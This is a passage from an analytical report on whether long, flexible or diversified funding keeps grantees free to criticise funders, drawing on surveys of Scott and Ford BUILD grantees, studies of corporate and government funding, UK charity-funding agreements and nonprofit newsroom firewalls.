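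BUILD also increased Ford's share of some organisations' funding, and 19% of grantees said the grant had left them more dependent on the foundation. On average, BUILD provided 34% of a grantee's budget in the Global South and 19% in the United States. The grant could make it harder for grantees to resist Ford's priorities even as it helped them resist those of other funders.

### When the money runs out

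The BUILD surveys show that a long grant protects grantees less as its end approaches. Asked about bad effects on their finances, 38% of respondents in 2024 said uncertainty over future BUILD money had disrupted their planning, up from 25% in 2021, and 30% said the growth it had paid for would not last beyond the grant, up from 16%. Only 15% chose none of the bad effects listed.

Ford's BUILD team aimed to tell grantees what would follow at least a year before their grants ended. But in early 2024, 56% of the organisations funded in 2019 did not yet know, though their grants ended that year. Some grantees had begun to cut back in the third year of the five because they expected not to be renewed. Others had assumed that Ford would renew. One told the evaluators, "We were expecting to be renewed for BUILD," and nobody had warned it that this might not happen. A director who does not know whether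 a grant will be renewed has reason to be careful about what she says, although the evaluators did not ask whether anyone was.

Grantees' views of their programme officers also became less favourable. In 2019, 83% said that their programme officer had had a large positive influence on the organisation. In 2024, 61% said so, and among American grantees the figure was 45%. Lower ratings tended to come from grantees that had lost Ford's funding or had heard nothing about it, so surveys of grantees' relationships with a funder partly measure whether the funder is still paying them.

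One survey question in the BUILD evidence comes close to measuring candour. In separate surveys, the Center for Effective Philanthropy asked grantees how comfortable they felt approaching Ford if a problem arose, on a scale from 1 to 7. BUILD grantees averaged 6.45 in 2017, 6.44 in 2020 and 6.38 in 2022, and the small decline was not statistically significant. These scores are very high, but the first comes from after the programme began, so they cannot show that BUILD made grantees more comfortable. It is also easier to tell a funder that a project is behind schedule than to tell it that its strategy is wrong.

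Ford gave some organisations a second BUILD grant and others a smaller or more restricted grant. Grantees with a second BUILD grant said they had shifted from fixing their internal systems to expanding their programmes. Some that moved to ordinary Ford grants found that they again had to manage several projects, each with its own programme officer, and had less money for their institutional needs. Among grantees with a second BUILD grant, 88% thought they were more financially resilient than before the programme, compared with 84% of those with other Ford money and 88% of those still waiting to hear.

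The evaluation cannot show how long these gains last after Ford's funding ends, because only five respondents knew that they would receive nothing more. The original plan included a second round of research, which might have followed them, but Ford ended the study after the first, citing the clarity of the findings and the work its upcoming change of leadership would require. Ford had commissioned the research partly to help it spread the BUILD approach across the whole foundation. It would be useful to know before then whether an organisation that grew for five years on flexible money can keep its new staff, and its new boldness with other funders, once the money stops.

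### Why long, flexible grants remain rare

Funders largely approve of long, unrestricted grants, but most do not give much money this way. The Center studied the reasons in *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (2020). According to a summary by Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, foundation leaders who gave few multi-year grants for general operations said that such grants did not fit their approach or had not been a priority. Some community foundations, which raise their money from local donors, thought their constraints prevented it. Leaders who did give such grants had chosen to do so deliberately, because they believed it would build trust, strengthen relationships and increase impact. These reasons did not include freeing grantees to disagree with them.

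Since then, attitudes have changed more than practice. In the 2024 survey, 52% of foundation leaders said their own foundation should give more six-figure, multi-year, unrestricted grants. When asked what was stopping them, 29% of this group gave the most common answer, that their foundation was already looking into it or wanted to do more of it. Another 24% said they lacked the resources, and the same share worried that promising money for future years would put the foundation at financial risk. Most of the foundations had discussed Scott's giving, but only 7% said it had some or a lot of influence on their own.

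People who had worked for a nonprofit that sought grants were slightly more likely to want more long, unrestricted funding, while people who had worked at foundations for over ten years were less likely to. The leader of a foundation that had switched to such grants called the change worthwhile but sometimes painful, because the foundation had to restructure its staff, reorganise its board meetings and stop funding some of its grantees. A foundation that doubles the size and length of its grants without increasing its budget will fund fewer organisations, and surveys of recipients leave out the ones that lose their funding.

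### Trust and accountability

Long, flexible grants are the best-studied part of trust-based philanthropy. Scott and Ford adopted different parts of the approach. Scott's gifts came with almost no paperwork or relationship with the funder, while Ford's came with programme officers, peer groups and technical help. Grantees' finances improved in both cases, so the money alone may explain most of that improvement. The evidence on relationships is mixed. Most grantees in Ford's BUILD programme reported more trust in 2021, but how well they later thought of programme officers depended a good deal on whether Ford had renewed their grants.

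Foundation leaders who doubt Scott's approach mostly ask how anyone would know that it works. Thirty-five percent thought it quite or very effective at increasing recipients' impact, and 36% said they did not know. "Without evidence, there's not much to take from it," one said. Others thought that when a funder asks for no reports, the rest of the field loses a chance to learn. About 60% believed recipients would be just as accountable for spending the money well as with any other grant, and about 20% thought they would be less accountable. Forty-six percent also objected that Scott's selection process was not transparent.

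The recipients' answers partly support the doubters. Almost 70% of them collected information on the effects of the gift, but the most common method was to count the people they served. About a quarter had commissioned or carried out an impact evaluation, and 2% a randomised trial. Some of the counts are impressive, with one organisation going from serving 6,000 people a year to 16,000. But a count does not show how well those people fared, or how many would have found help elsewhere.

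The foundation leaders surveyed worried most about a funding cliff, when the gift is gone and the organisation cannot pay for what it started, and 62% named this as a drawback. Among recipients, only 7% expected a lot of difficulty in covering continuing costs, and 21% expected some. An earlier five-year analysis of large unrestricted grants from the Ballmer Group, another American funder, also found that most of the problems donors feared had not appeared. Recipients know their own accounts better than foundations do, but most of Scott's recipients had not finished spending the gift when they answered, so few of them had yet had to manage without it.

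Requiring grantees to prove results can threaten their independence by giving a funder a pretext to drop a critic. It can also protect them, because a funder that judges by published results has less room to drop a critic quietly than one that judges by private impressions. Much depends on who chooses the measure. If a foundation pays a job centre by the number of people it places, the centre will favour the applicants who are easiest to place, whatever its staff think is right. As a compromise, BUILD let its grantees decide what to strengthen and had outside evaluators ask them later how it had gone.

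The complaint about transparency is stronger than the one about reporting. An organisation that Scott's team passed over in its quiet research may not know that the team considered it, or why it was rejected. In 2023 Scott also ran an open call to which organisations could apply, but the Center's study left out the 361 resulting grants. Comparing the two groups of grantees might have shown whether those who had to apply, and so describe themselves to a donor, felt less free afterwards.

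### Who paid, and who answered

Scott and Ford also funded the researchers who studied their grants. Scott gave the Center $10 million. The Center left itself out of the sample and paid for the study with other donors' money, but one of those donors was Ford, whose BUILD programme the study cites as a similar success. Ford also paid for both evaluations of BUILD. These ties do not show that the findings are wrong. The tax returns do not depend on anyone's goodwill, and NIRAS published harsh comments on Ford's handling of renewals. But the researchers depend on foundation money, as the grantees they study do, and they chose which questions to ask.

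The Center told Scott's recipients that it hoped the research would influence how other donors give. Nearly all of them would like other donors to give the way she does, so they also had a reason to answer positively. The Center's promise of confidentiality protected leaders who wanted to complain, but it did not remove this incentive. More than half of the recipients did not reply. The researchers could check only whether these differed in size and location, and found that the largest organisations were slightly less likely to reply.

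In the BUILD survey, 97% of grantees that received more than 30% of their budget from the programme said it had contributed to their impact to a large extent, compared with 78% of the others. More money may have done more good, and the evaluators point out that such money is scarce in the Global South, where many of the dependent grantees work. But grantees may also have praised the programme more because they needed it more.

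Another result suggests that grantees were not praising the programme to win more money. Of the 32 grantees that already had a second BUILD grant, 91% credited the programme with a large contribution to their impact, compared with 77% of the 26 still waiting to hear about further money, who had the most to gain from flattery. With groups this small, the gap reflects the answers of only a few organisations. Ford may also have renewed the grants of successful organisations sooner, which would help explain the gap.

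The way Dwyer-Voss and colleagues quote people also hints at how candid grantees were. Grantees that praise BUILD are often named, but nearly all the complaints about Ford's silence over renewal are anonymous. The exception is Sekou Siby, who said that his organisation, the restaurant workers' group ROC United, had too little time to find out whether the money would continue. The evaluators identify him as its former president, though he may still have held the post when he spoke. They quoted people only with their written consent, which may partly explain the pattern.

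## Statistical studies: does money change what grantees say, and does diversification help?

The surveys of Scott's and Ford's grantees relied on what organisations were willing to tell researchers. Other scholars have compared organisations' public actions, such as lobbying or writing to a regulator, with their sources of funding. In most of this work the funder is a company or a government, so the results apply only partly to private foundations.

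### Corporate grants and public comments

An American federal agency making a regulation normally has to publish a draft and give the public 30 to 60 days to comment. It must consider the comments and discusses them when it publishes the final rule. Companies comment in their own interest, so an agency may have more trust in a charity or research group that makes the same point. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines whether companies' charitable grants affect which rules nonprofits comment on and what they write.

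The researchers collected about 981,000 comments that organisations submitted on rules from 2003 to 2016. They matched the comments to the tax filings of foundations linked to America's largest companies. The foundations must list every grant above $5,000 in these filings. The data cover 892 companies that commented on at least one rule, and about 11,000 nonprofits that received a corporate grant and also commented.

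In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which tries to improve poor and minority families' access to housing and credit. In 2011 both organisations commented on a proposed rule meant to discourage risky mortgages, and both warned that it would keep some borrowers from buying a home. The bank stood to gain from a weaker rule, but the institute, which campaigns for affordable mortgages, had its own reasons to object. Bertrand and colleagues use the case as an illustration and do not accuse either side of deception. They could not tell from one case whether the grant made a difference, so they looked for patterns across all the companies and nonprofits they studied.

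### Separating influence from shared views

A drug company's foundation will tend to fund health charities, and the company and the charities will both tend to comment on health regulations, whether or not the grants have any effect. To address this, Bertrand and colleagues made their comparison stricter in steps. For every possible pair of a company and a nonprofit, they recorded whether both had commented on the same rule in a given year, which they call co-commenting, and whether the company had given the nonprofit money in that year or the year before. On average, 175 in every 100,000 pairs co-commented in a year. The table shows how many more did so when there was a recent grant.

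| What the comparison takes into account | Extra co-commenting pairs per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The calendar year only | 1,167 |
| The year, and how active each company and each nonprofit generally is | 727 |
| The year, and how often this particular pair co-comments | 133 |
| The particular pair, and how active the company and the nonprofit each were in that year | 80 |

The number drops to 133 when the researchers compare each pair with itself, checking whether the two organisations co-commented more often around the time of a grant than in other years. Lasting shared interests cannot explain the remaining difference, because the pair has those interests every year. The figure of 80 also allows for the possibility that a nonprofit with new money comments more on everything. Close to nine-tenths of the original difference disappears when each pair is compared with itself, so most of it probably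 reflects whom companies choose to fund.

Pairs with a recent grant co-commented at a rate of roughly 1,340 per 100,000. If the grants caused 133 of those, they raised the rate by about 11% over what it would have been without them. Bertrand and colleagues describe the 133 as a 76% increase because they compare it with the average of 175, which includes millions of pairs with nothing in common, such as a bank and an aquarium.

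The timing of grants also helps to separate influence from agreement. In the strictest comparison, grants made before the comments predicted co-commenting, but grants made in the year after did not. If a company and a nonprofit had drawn closer for some passing reason, the later grants should have predicted co-commenting about as well as the earlier ones. The result also counts against the idea that companies mainly reward nonprofits for their comments afterwards.

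These checks don't rule out a more innocent explanation. Large companies employ people to follow what agencies are planning, so a company could see a rule coming and give money to a nonprofit that already agrees with the company. The grant might pay for the staff time to write a comment without changing what the comment says. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", as opposed to "comments for sale", where nonprofits change what they write in return for money. Under facilitation, the nonprofit keeps its own opinions, and the company has influence by choosing which nonprofits to fund. The regulator can still be misled, because it hears more from the nonprofits that companies like and usually doesn't know about the grants.

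### Whether the wording moves closer

To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers compared the texts of the comments. Their software turned each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, giving more weight to words that few other comments used, then scored how similar the lists were. Two comments that both discuss down payments at length would score higher than two that share only common banking terms.

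Within the same nonprofit-company pair, the nonprofit's comment was closer to the company's after a recent grant than at other times, by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is like moving from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. The estimate misses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. So does an estimate of 3.2% from a comparison within the same agency, industry and type of nonprofit, which was meant to hold the topic roughly constant. An estimate of 4.7% is clearly significant, but it allows only for how each organisation writes in general, not for how alike the pair's comments usually are.

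Similar words can also express opposite opinions, so the researchers scored how negative each comment was. Companies and their recent grantees were no further apart in tone than other pairs, which suggests that the grantees were not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. But they were no closer either, so the evidence that grants affect which rules nonprofits comment on is much stronger than the evidence that grants change their opinions.

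Companies seem to benefit when their grantees comment on the same rules. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly name commenters were also more than twice as likely to mention the company in these cases. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. Companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules, or 47% of what they spent on lobbying those agencies.

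*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Most of the giving probably has other motives, but the political share would still be 2.5 times what companies give each year through political action committees, which collect money for election campaigns.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Co-commenting includes nonprofits that object to their donor's position as well as those that support it. If a grant leads one nonprofit to write in support and another to withhold an objection, the two changes cancel out. The rise in co-commenting is therefore net of any such silences, and there could still be a good deal of self-censorship. Bertrand and colleagues considered whether companies pay experts "hush money". They found that companies more often funded nonprofits with expertise on an agency when the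 companies were commenting on its rules, and argued that patterns like this help rule the idea out. Their argument concerns the average grant, so some companies could still have paid for silence in individual cases.

They also collected such cases from journalists, court files and campaigners. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities. It dropped the campaign in 2010, the year after it received over $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. In Florida, an electricity company doubled its donations to the state branch of the NAACP in 2014, while pressing regulators to restrict rooftop solar power. The branch filed comments supporting the company, copying its lobbying material word for word.

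Retaliation appears less often in these accounts. A branch of the NAACP in St. Louis criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency, then asked its regular donor Peabody Coal about a missing grant. According to the NAACP, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends," and complained that the branch had "talked bad about coal". Philip Morris's funding for the Young Women's Christian Association ended after the association signed a public letter against tobacco marketing.

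Such cases show that the fear of losing a grant can be well founded, but not how often it is. They came to light only because somebody leaked a document, sued or investigated. Most of the donors also stood to gain or lose millions of dollars from the policy in question. A private foundation usually has no such commercial stake, although it may care just as much about the policy.

Nonprofits that focused on research or policy commented more than others, but a grant had less effect on whether they did, perhaps because they had firmer views or would have commented anyway. The finding is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that research institutes and think tanks are less open to influence.

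### Government money and political activity

Governments are a much larger source of money than companies. In 1997 they provided 37% of the revenue of American nonprofits, which also spend a good deal of time trying to influence governments. When President George W. Bush proposed giving more public money to religious groups that provide social services, some critics feared that churches would lose their "prophetic voice", meaning their readiness to criticise the state.

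Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, studied two groups of organisations whose main purpose was not political. The first came from the 1998 National Congregations Study, in which researchers interviewed one leader from each of 1,236 American congregations. The interviewers asked about eight kinds of political activity, such as lobbying, registering voters and joining demonstrations. About 3% of congregations received government money for social services. Of these, 59% had taken part in at least one activity, compared with 41% of the rest.

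Some congregations are more outgoing, and may both apply for grants and go on marches for that reason. Chaves and colleagues therefore built a scale of community involvement from questions such as whether the congregation ran social programmes or lent its building to outside groups. They controlled for this scale, along with size, denomination, race, income and other characteristics. All eight activities were still more common among funded congregations, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The odds that a funded congregation had helped to organise a demonstration or march were about three and a half times those of a similar unfunded one.

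The other group was a sample of nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul. Researchers interviewed the heads of 229 organisations in 1980 and returned four times up to 1994, when 156 were still taking part. They could therefore see whether an organisation with government money at one interview had lobbied by the next.

| Period | Lobbied, among those with government money at the start | Lobbied, among those without |
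|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984 | 35% | 13% |
| 1984 to 1988 | 33% | 16% |
| 1988 to 1992 | 25% | 20% |
| 1992 to 1994 | 40% | 17% |

Chaves and colleagues then controlled for each organisation's size, age, field, community involvement and, where they could, its earlier lobbying. They measured government money in three ways for each period: whether the organisation received any, the amount, and its share of the organisation's revenue. Of the twelve estimates, three were significantly positive and nine were not significantly different from zero. They also tested whether lobbying brought in government money, and found only scattered signs that it did.

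### Why dependence on government may not silence anyone

The results surprised people who expected grantees to avoid opposing their funders. Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that some grantees do, citing research on Chicago in the civil rights era, when some of the city's major Black churches stayed passive because they depended on Mayor Richard Daley's patronage. Some nonprofits also keep quiet because they misunderstand the law. In a 2000 survey, 68% of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that an organisation with any government funding could not lobby at all.

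Other forces push the opposite way. An organisation with a government contract has a financial reason to lobby for more money or better rates. The government may also need the organisation. If only two charities in a city can run its shelters, officials will hesitate to drop one for criticising the mayor. Chaves and colleagues could measure only the combined effect of these forces.

A foundation's grantees have less of both these protections. A foundation has no legislature that they can lobby for a bigger budget, and it rarely depends on a particular grantee to meet a legal duty. So private grants might silence grantees even if government money never did.

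The measures used by Chaves and colleagues also record whether an organisation lobbied, but not what it asked for. A charity that stops criticising the welfare department and starts asking it for higher fees would count as lobbying in both periods. A charity can also change its target, for example by attacking the federal government while softening its criticism of the city that pays its rent. For most activities, the researchers could not tell one phone call from a year-long campaign. They argue that if funding generally reduced the intensity of political work, some organisations would have stopped altogether, and the yes-or-no answers would show it. This is reasonable for large reductions, but an organisation could moderate its tone considerably without stopping.

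Few of the organisations depended heavily on government money. Only seven congregations received more than 10% of their income from it, and none received more than 27%. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, between 15% and 20% of the organisations received more than two-thirds of their income from it. Chaves and colleagues looked for a level of dependence at which activity begins to be suppressed and found no consistent sign of one, but they acknowledge that they may have had too few heavily dependent organisations to detect it. Small and new organisations were also the most likely to drop out of the interviews.

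Evidence from Europe points the other way. Among non-governmental organisations on the European Union's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that try to influence EU institutions, those that got a larger share of their budget from governments spent less on lobbying. Spending figures can show a reduction in lobbying that a yes-or-no question would miss, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the finding doesn't establish that government money reduces lobbying, because a group that mainly delivers aid may attract more government money and also have less reason to lobby.

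Some organisations have changed their structure or funding so that they can speak freely. Chaves and colleagues describe a charity for children with learning disabilities whose leaders wanted to oppose state budget cuts while receiving more than $4 million from the state. They split it into two organisations, one to campaign and the other to hold the contracts. The founder of a child advocacy group in Ohio refused government money so that the group could be "a pure voice for children". Neither would show up as a case of suppression in a survey of lobbying, although both had acted to avoid it.

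### Diversified revenue and financial health

Diversification is the only safeguard with a large statistical literature of its own, but almost all of it is about money. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, the nonprofit scholars Hager and Hung weigh the protection of having several revenue sources against the possibility of slower growth. Spreading money across safe sources may produce slow, steady growth, like a savings account, while taking more risk may lead to larger losses in a bad year but more money in the end.

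Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier studies and found a small positive link between diversification and financial health, but individual studies disagree widely. *Revenue composition and financial health* followed 11,335 American nonprofits that work in emergency health and humanitarian aid from 2003 to 2020, and reported that diversification harmed their finances. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the Nonprofit Finance Fund, which lends to and advises nonprofits, used the tax returns of 1,085 youth organisations to test several common beliefs, including that diverse revenue improves financial health, and concluded that conventional wisdom often didn't match reality.

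Well-run organisations attract more kinds of income, which is part of why it is hard to tell whether diversification helps. If a museum has healthy reserves, and also a shop, a membership scheme and several grants, a good director may be responsible for all of it. Studies that follow the same organisations over time reduce this problem, but a change of director can still improve the reserves and the range of income together.

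These studies also tend to measure how a grantee's revenue is spread across sources, usually broad types such as government grants, private donations and fees, rather than how much it depends on a particular funder. Researchers commonly use an index that adds up the squares of each source's share of revenue, so a single source scores 1, the maximum concentration, and four equal sources score 0.25. Suppose a research institute has ten foundations that each provide a tenth of its budget. It scores 1 because all its money is of one type, although offending any one foundation would put only a tenth of its budget at risk. A second institute gets half its budget from one foundation, 30% from fees and 20% from investments. It scores 0.38 and counts as fairly diversified, but losing the foundation would be a disaster.

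### The case for concentrating

The belief that organisations grow faster on concentrated funding rests on the idea that each type of income needs its own skills. A charity that wins government contracts needs people who understand procurement rules, while one that lives on small donations needs people who can write appeals and run a database. A charity with four staff probably can't do several of these well, but if it keeps to one type of income, it can get better at raising it every year and bring in more money.

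Portfolio theory, developed for investors, similarly predicts that diversification makes an organisation's income steadier but lowers the amount it can expect. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested this among nonprofits with a new measure of volatility, and concluded that the trade-off should not be assumed. A grantee may therefore be able to seek several funders without giving up growth.

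There is better evidence that a dominant funder can drive out others. *The crowding-out effect within government funding* tracked American nonprofits working in international development from 1995 to 2014 and found that those receiving more from their major government funder received significantly less from other government funders. The effect was weaker in larger organisations, which have the capacity to manage several relationships. A big grant can therefore make a small grantee more dependent both by increasing what the main funder gives and by reducing what others give. Many of Scott's recipients reported instead that her gift made other fundraising easier, but hers was usually a single gift and carried the prestige of having passed her team's scrutiny.

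Growth and independence conflict only when a group's concentrated income comes from few people. A campaign group that lives entirely on monthly donations from 20,000 members depends on one type of income, but no single member has any leverage over it. Its members may still punish it together if it says something most of them dislike. A group that concentrates on foundation grants can end up with one funder and a payroll that only that funder can meet. It will then find it harder to speak up than it did when it was small.

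### Testing a safeguard directly

None of these studies of diversification recorded what the organisations said. The closest thing to a test comes from Minneapolis and St. Paul, where Chaves and colleagues had data on the government's share of each organisation's revenue and on the organisation's later lobbying. Organisations with a lower government share did not lobby more, and in the first period they lobbied significantly less. This is weak evidence about whether diversification helps, because lobbying a government is often a way of asking it for money.

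The method used in *Hall of Mirrors* could better test whether diversification helps. Bertrand and colleagues found that the effect of a corporate grant varied with the importance of the rule and the concentration of the company's industry, but their article does not break the effect down by the share of the nonprofit's budget that the company provided. If dependence gives a donor leverage, the effect should be small where a grant is 2% of the budget and large where it is 40%. Researchers could make that comparison using the tax returns that most sizeable American nonprofits file. They could also compare one-year grants with five-year grants, or restricted grants with unrestricted ones, if funders published their grant terms in a consistent form.

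Even a good result from such a test would be hard to interpret, because funders may give long grants mainly to organisations that already agree with them. Comparing each grantee with itself, before and after its terms changed, would rule out lasting agreement as an explanation, but not a recent change in either side's views. The best evidence would come from a funder that had more suitable applicants for long grants than it could afford and chose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare what the winners and losers published over the next few years. They would still have trouble counting criticism of the funder itself, because no agency invites public comments on foundations.

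## Case histories outside AI: written guarantees and intermediaries

Nobody has run such a lottery, so the most detailed evidence comes from single organisations that adopted a safeguard, or did without one, and then came under strain. In the five cases below, the funder had an obvious stake in the grantee's work. The funders include a government that charities criticise, foundations that want news coverage of their causes, and companies that make cars, cigarettes and search engines. These cases are harder tests than an ordinary foundation grant, and they show more clearly where a safeguard fails.

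### The British government and its charities

In the Compact, a written agreement with charities first made in 1998 and renewed in 2010, the British government promised that charities could campaign whatever their financial relationship with the state. The Compact was still in force on 6 February 2016, when the government announced a new clause for all central government grant agreements. In *Anti-advocacy clause could create risks for charities receiving government grants*, O'Brien traces charities' worries to early 2015, when the Department for Communities and Local Government announced a similar measure.

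Mondaq, a website that carries legal articles, reproduced the text that departments were to put into every agreement signed or renewed after 1 May 2016. Grantees could not spend the grant on any "activity intended to influence or attempt to influence Parliament, government or political parties", or on trying to influence laws, regulations or the award of grants and contracts. The government argued that charities would stay free to speak because they could lobby with money from other sources.

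This protected charities unequally. Suppose a homelessness charity pays half of its policy officer's salary from a government grant and half from donations. If a committee of MPs asks her about rough sleeping, the charity can pay for her time from the donations. A charity funded entirely by government grants has no other money to use, so the clause would have silenced the most dependent grantees and only inconvenienced the others. University researchers, who also rely partly on government grants and advise ministers, objected too.

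The Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO) argued that charities have a duty to lobby government and that the law already stopped them campaigning for political parties. Ministers paused the anti-lobbying clause in April and replaced it on 2 December with a set of grant standards, described in the Cabinet Office's *New standards announced for government grants*. According to VONNE's *Cabinet Office makes resolution to the anti-lobbying clause*, there are ten standards, and the sixth requires each grant agreement to set out what the grantee may spend the money on.

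The Cabinet Office said the standards would stop grantees wasting money on activities outside the agreement, "such as political lobbying". In the same announcement, the minister for civil society said they would better protect charities' role in speaking out. Both could be true, because a department could now pay for advocacy if it wrote it into the grant, though the decision remained with the department. ACEVO, which represents charity leaders, welcomed the change but expected some confusion over which costs were eligible. In *Wishing a fond farewell to the dreaded anti-advocacy clause* (2016), SCVO called the change a victory that fell short of what it wanted. Departments also had to review every grant at least once a year, which does not help a charity that wants secure funding.

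In July 2025 a Labour government replaced the Compact with the Civil Society Covenant, after consulting more than 1,200 organisations. The UK government's *Civil Society Covenant* (2025) states that "Government respects the independence and legitimacy of civil society organisations to advocate and campaign", including through peaceful protest. The government also promises not to treat organisations that have disagreed with its policies "any less favourably by excluding them from policy discussions or funding opportunities". The promise applies to departments, their agencies, English local authorities and the health service. In return, charities accept that ministers are entitled to make the decisions.

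This non-retaliation commitment is fairly precise about the conduct it protects and the penalties it rules out, but much vaguer about enforcement. A Joint Council of senior people from government and charities oversees the Covenant, and the two sides are to report each year on what they have done. The text specifies no sanction for a department that breaks the promise and includes no one to whom a rejected charity can appeal.

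The UK government's *Illustration document* lists among its warning signs that charities report censoring themselves for fear of the consequences, "despite the terms of the Covenant". Few funders admit in advance that their grantees may be too afraid to use a written guarantee. Repeated anonymous surveys of charities could properly test whether this is happening. The document also counts it as progress when partners warn each other about campaigns in advance. This is ordinary courtesy, but it also gives a department time to object to a charity's critical report.

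The early signs are mixed. The day after the launch, Civil Society's *No plans to change campaigning laws for charities, says culture secretary* (2025) reported that Lisa Nandy, the responsible minister, did not intend to repeal any of the recent laws that charities say restrict them. Rob Preston, in *The Compact is dead, long live the Civil Society Covenant*, names three of these laws, on lobbying, elections and public order. The three laws led CIVICUS Monitor, which rates countries' civic freedoms, to downgrade the United Kingdom to "obstructed". In *The Civil Society Covenant* (2025), Bond, the network of British aid organisations, welcomes the words on protest but says they are at odds with many campaigners' experience. A charity might therefore keep its grant after criticising a minister but still face legal limits on its next demonstration.

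The law firm Stone King (2025) thought charities might now be able to challenge "gagging" clauses in their agreements. The wording of those agreements may matter more than the Covenant's principles, because a charity can take a contract to court. According to the UK government's *Civil Society Covenant* programme page, officials have reviewed the model grant agreements and promised to update them. But the government's description of the Covenant has become gentler. In its overview *The Civil Society Covenant* (March 2026), it calls the Covenant a tool to start conversations and says its success depends on long-term commitment from all parties.

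This evidence concerns the text and the law around it. The real test would be what happens when a charity attacks a department's policy and then applies to it for money. Until there are enough such cases to count, the best guide is the Compact, whose promise did not stop ministers from announcing the 2016 clause. Charities and scientists got that clause reversed in ten months by protesting together, which a single grantee that loses its renewal can't do.

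### The firewall in nonprofit news

Newspapers that depended on advertising developed a firewall between the staff who sold advertisements and the staff who chose the stories. Many newsrooms now depend on foundation grants instead. In the United States, the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), a network of about 500 such newsrooms, has adapted the firewall to donors.

The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN)'s *Membership Standards* require each member newsroom to publish a policy stating that nobody outside it influences its coverage decisions. When INN assesses a newsroom, it also considers whether the newsroom's grant and donor agreements include this policy, so that a foundation agrees to it before paying. Members name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, and anonymous gifts should generally not exceed 15% of revenue. INN recommends using anonymous money only for general support,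 where the donor can't tie it to a story.

Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, sets out its guarantees in *Our Editorial Independence Policy*. It keeps full authority over its content, separates decisions about coverage from all sources of revenue, and gives donors no right to review its articles. It accepts gifts for its general support, but accepting them does not imply endorsing the donor.

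Some newsrooms once went further and kept reporters from knowing who funded them. INN now rejects this approach, arguing that outsiders can't tell whether the separation holds and that journalists can behave ethically while knowing who their funders are. It prefers disclosure, which lets readers judge for themselves. But disclosure mainly protects readers, and if an editor drops a story about a donor, readers have nothing to compare with the donor list.

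Two sets of surveys show how common the firewall is. *Charting new ground* (Rosenstiel, Buzenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports 2015 surveys of 94 nonprofit newsrooms and 63 funders of journalism. Only 35% of the newsrooms had written guidelines on editorial independence, and only 10% of the funders required their grantees to have them. The researchers concluded that editorial independence depended heavily on good intentions. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023) repeated many of the questions in 2023 with 293 nonprofit newsrooms and 129 funders.

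| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms with written rules on whose money they accept | 37% | 48% |
| Newsrooms with a written policy on naming donors | 50% | 68% |
| Newsrooms whose funders never see content before publication | 96% | 92% |
| Funders that pay for journalism on issues where they also try to change policy | 52% | 57% |
| Funders that have paid, or offered to pay, for a particular story, series or investigation | 59% | 42% |

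Neither group was a random sample, and the wording of some questions changed, so differences of a few points mean little. The rise in written policies is larger, partly because INN made naming donors a condition of membership. Funders have changed less, and in 2023, 64% had no written rules on their own role in grantees' editorial decisions.

Funders still try to influence coverage fairly often, usually by offering money. In 2023, 36% of newsrooms said a foundation had offered to pay for a specific investigation or series, and 69% of those had accepted. Two-thirds of those that accepted said the project was already on their list, so about 8% of all newsrooms may have taken on a project because a foundation offered to pay for it. Open interference seems much rarer. Seventy per cent said they had never changed content after a funder's comments, and 23% said no funder had ever asked them to.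 The researchers did not report how many of the 70% had turned down a request.

The 2023 researchers also asked newsrooms whether their relationship with a funder had ever influenced coverage, even without any explicit conversation. This is close to the question that was missing from the surveys of Scott's and Ford's grantees. Nineteen per cent of newsrooms had covered a topic more because a funder cared about it, and 1% had avoided an issue because it might conflict with a funder's other activities. Three-quarters said they had never taken funders' interests into account.

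This 1% is the most direct survey figure on self-censorship in the evidence so far, but it is probably too low. Whoever filled in the form answered for the whole newsroom and may not know which ideas reporters never raised. The extra coverage is easier to admit, since an editor can defend each of those articles on its merits. Funders and newsrooms also describe the same dealings differently. In 2015, 17% of funders said they discussed specific stories or the problems those stories would expose, compared with 7% of newsrooms. The larger figure may be nearer the truth, because newsrooms have more reason to play down such talks.

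In 2023, 45% of the newsrooms had published a story about one of their own funders or partners. Among those that were not public broadcasters, 63% mentioned the funding in every such story. The researchers did not ask how critical the stories were or whether the funder renewed its grant afterwards, which would have shown more about the newsrooms' independence.

In 2015, 66% of nonprofit newsrooms relied on fewer than ten donors for most of their revenue. INN's communications director told Columbia Journalism Review that worry over donors is overblown, because people once said the same about advertisers. But newspapers were safe from advertisers partly because they had so many of them. Rosenstiel and colleagues also mention a New Orleans news organisation that may have lost its office at a university because of its reporting on the university's president.

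The American Press Institute's *As nonprofit funding of news grows, what are the best practices* explains how 18 funders, news executives and scholars drafted guidelines for funders in October 2016, each side commenting on the other's text. According to a summary by NASW (2017), the American association of science writers, these voluntary guidelines advise funders not to review articles before publication, try to influence conclusions or be the only backer of a particular story. INN has somewhat more power over newsrooms, because many foundations use its standards to decide who qualifies for a grant. A newsroom that abandons its policy can lose its INN membership and some of its funding, while a foundation that pressures a newsroom faces no comparable penalty.

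### The Health Effects Institute

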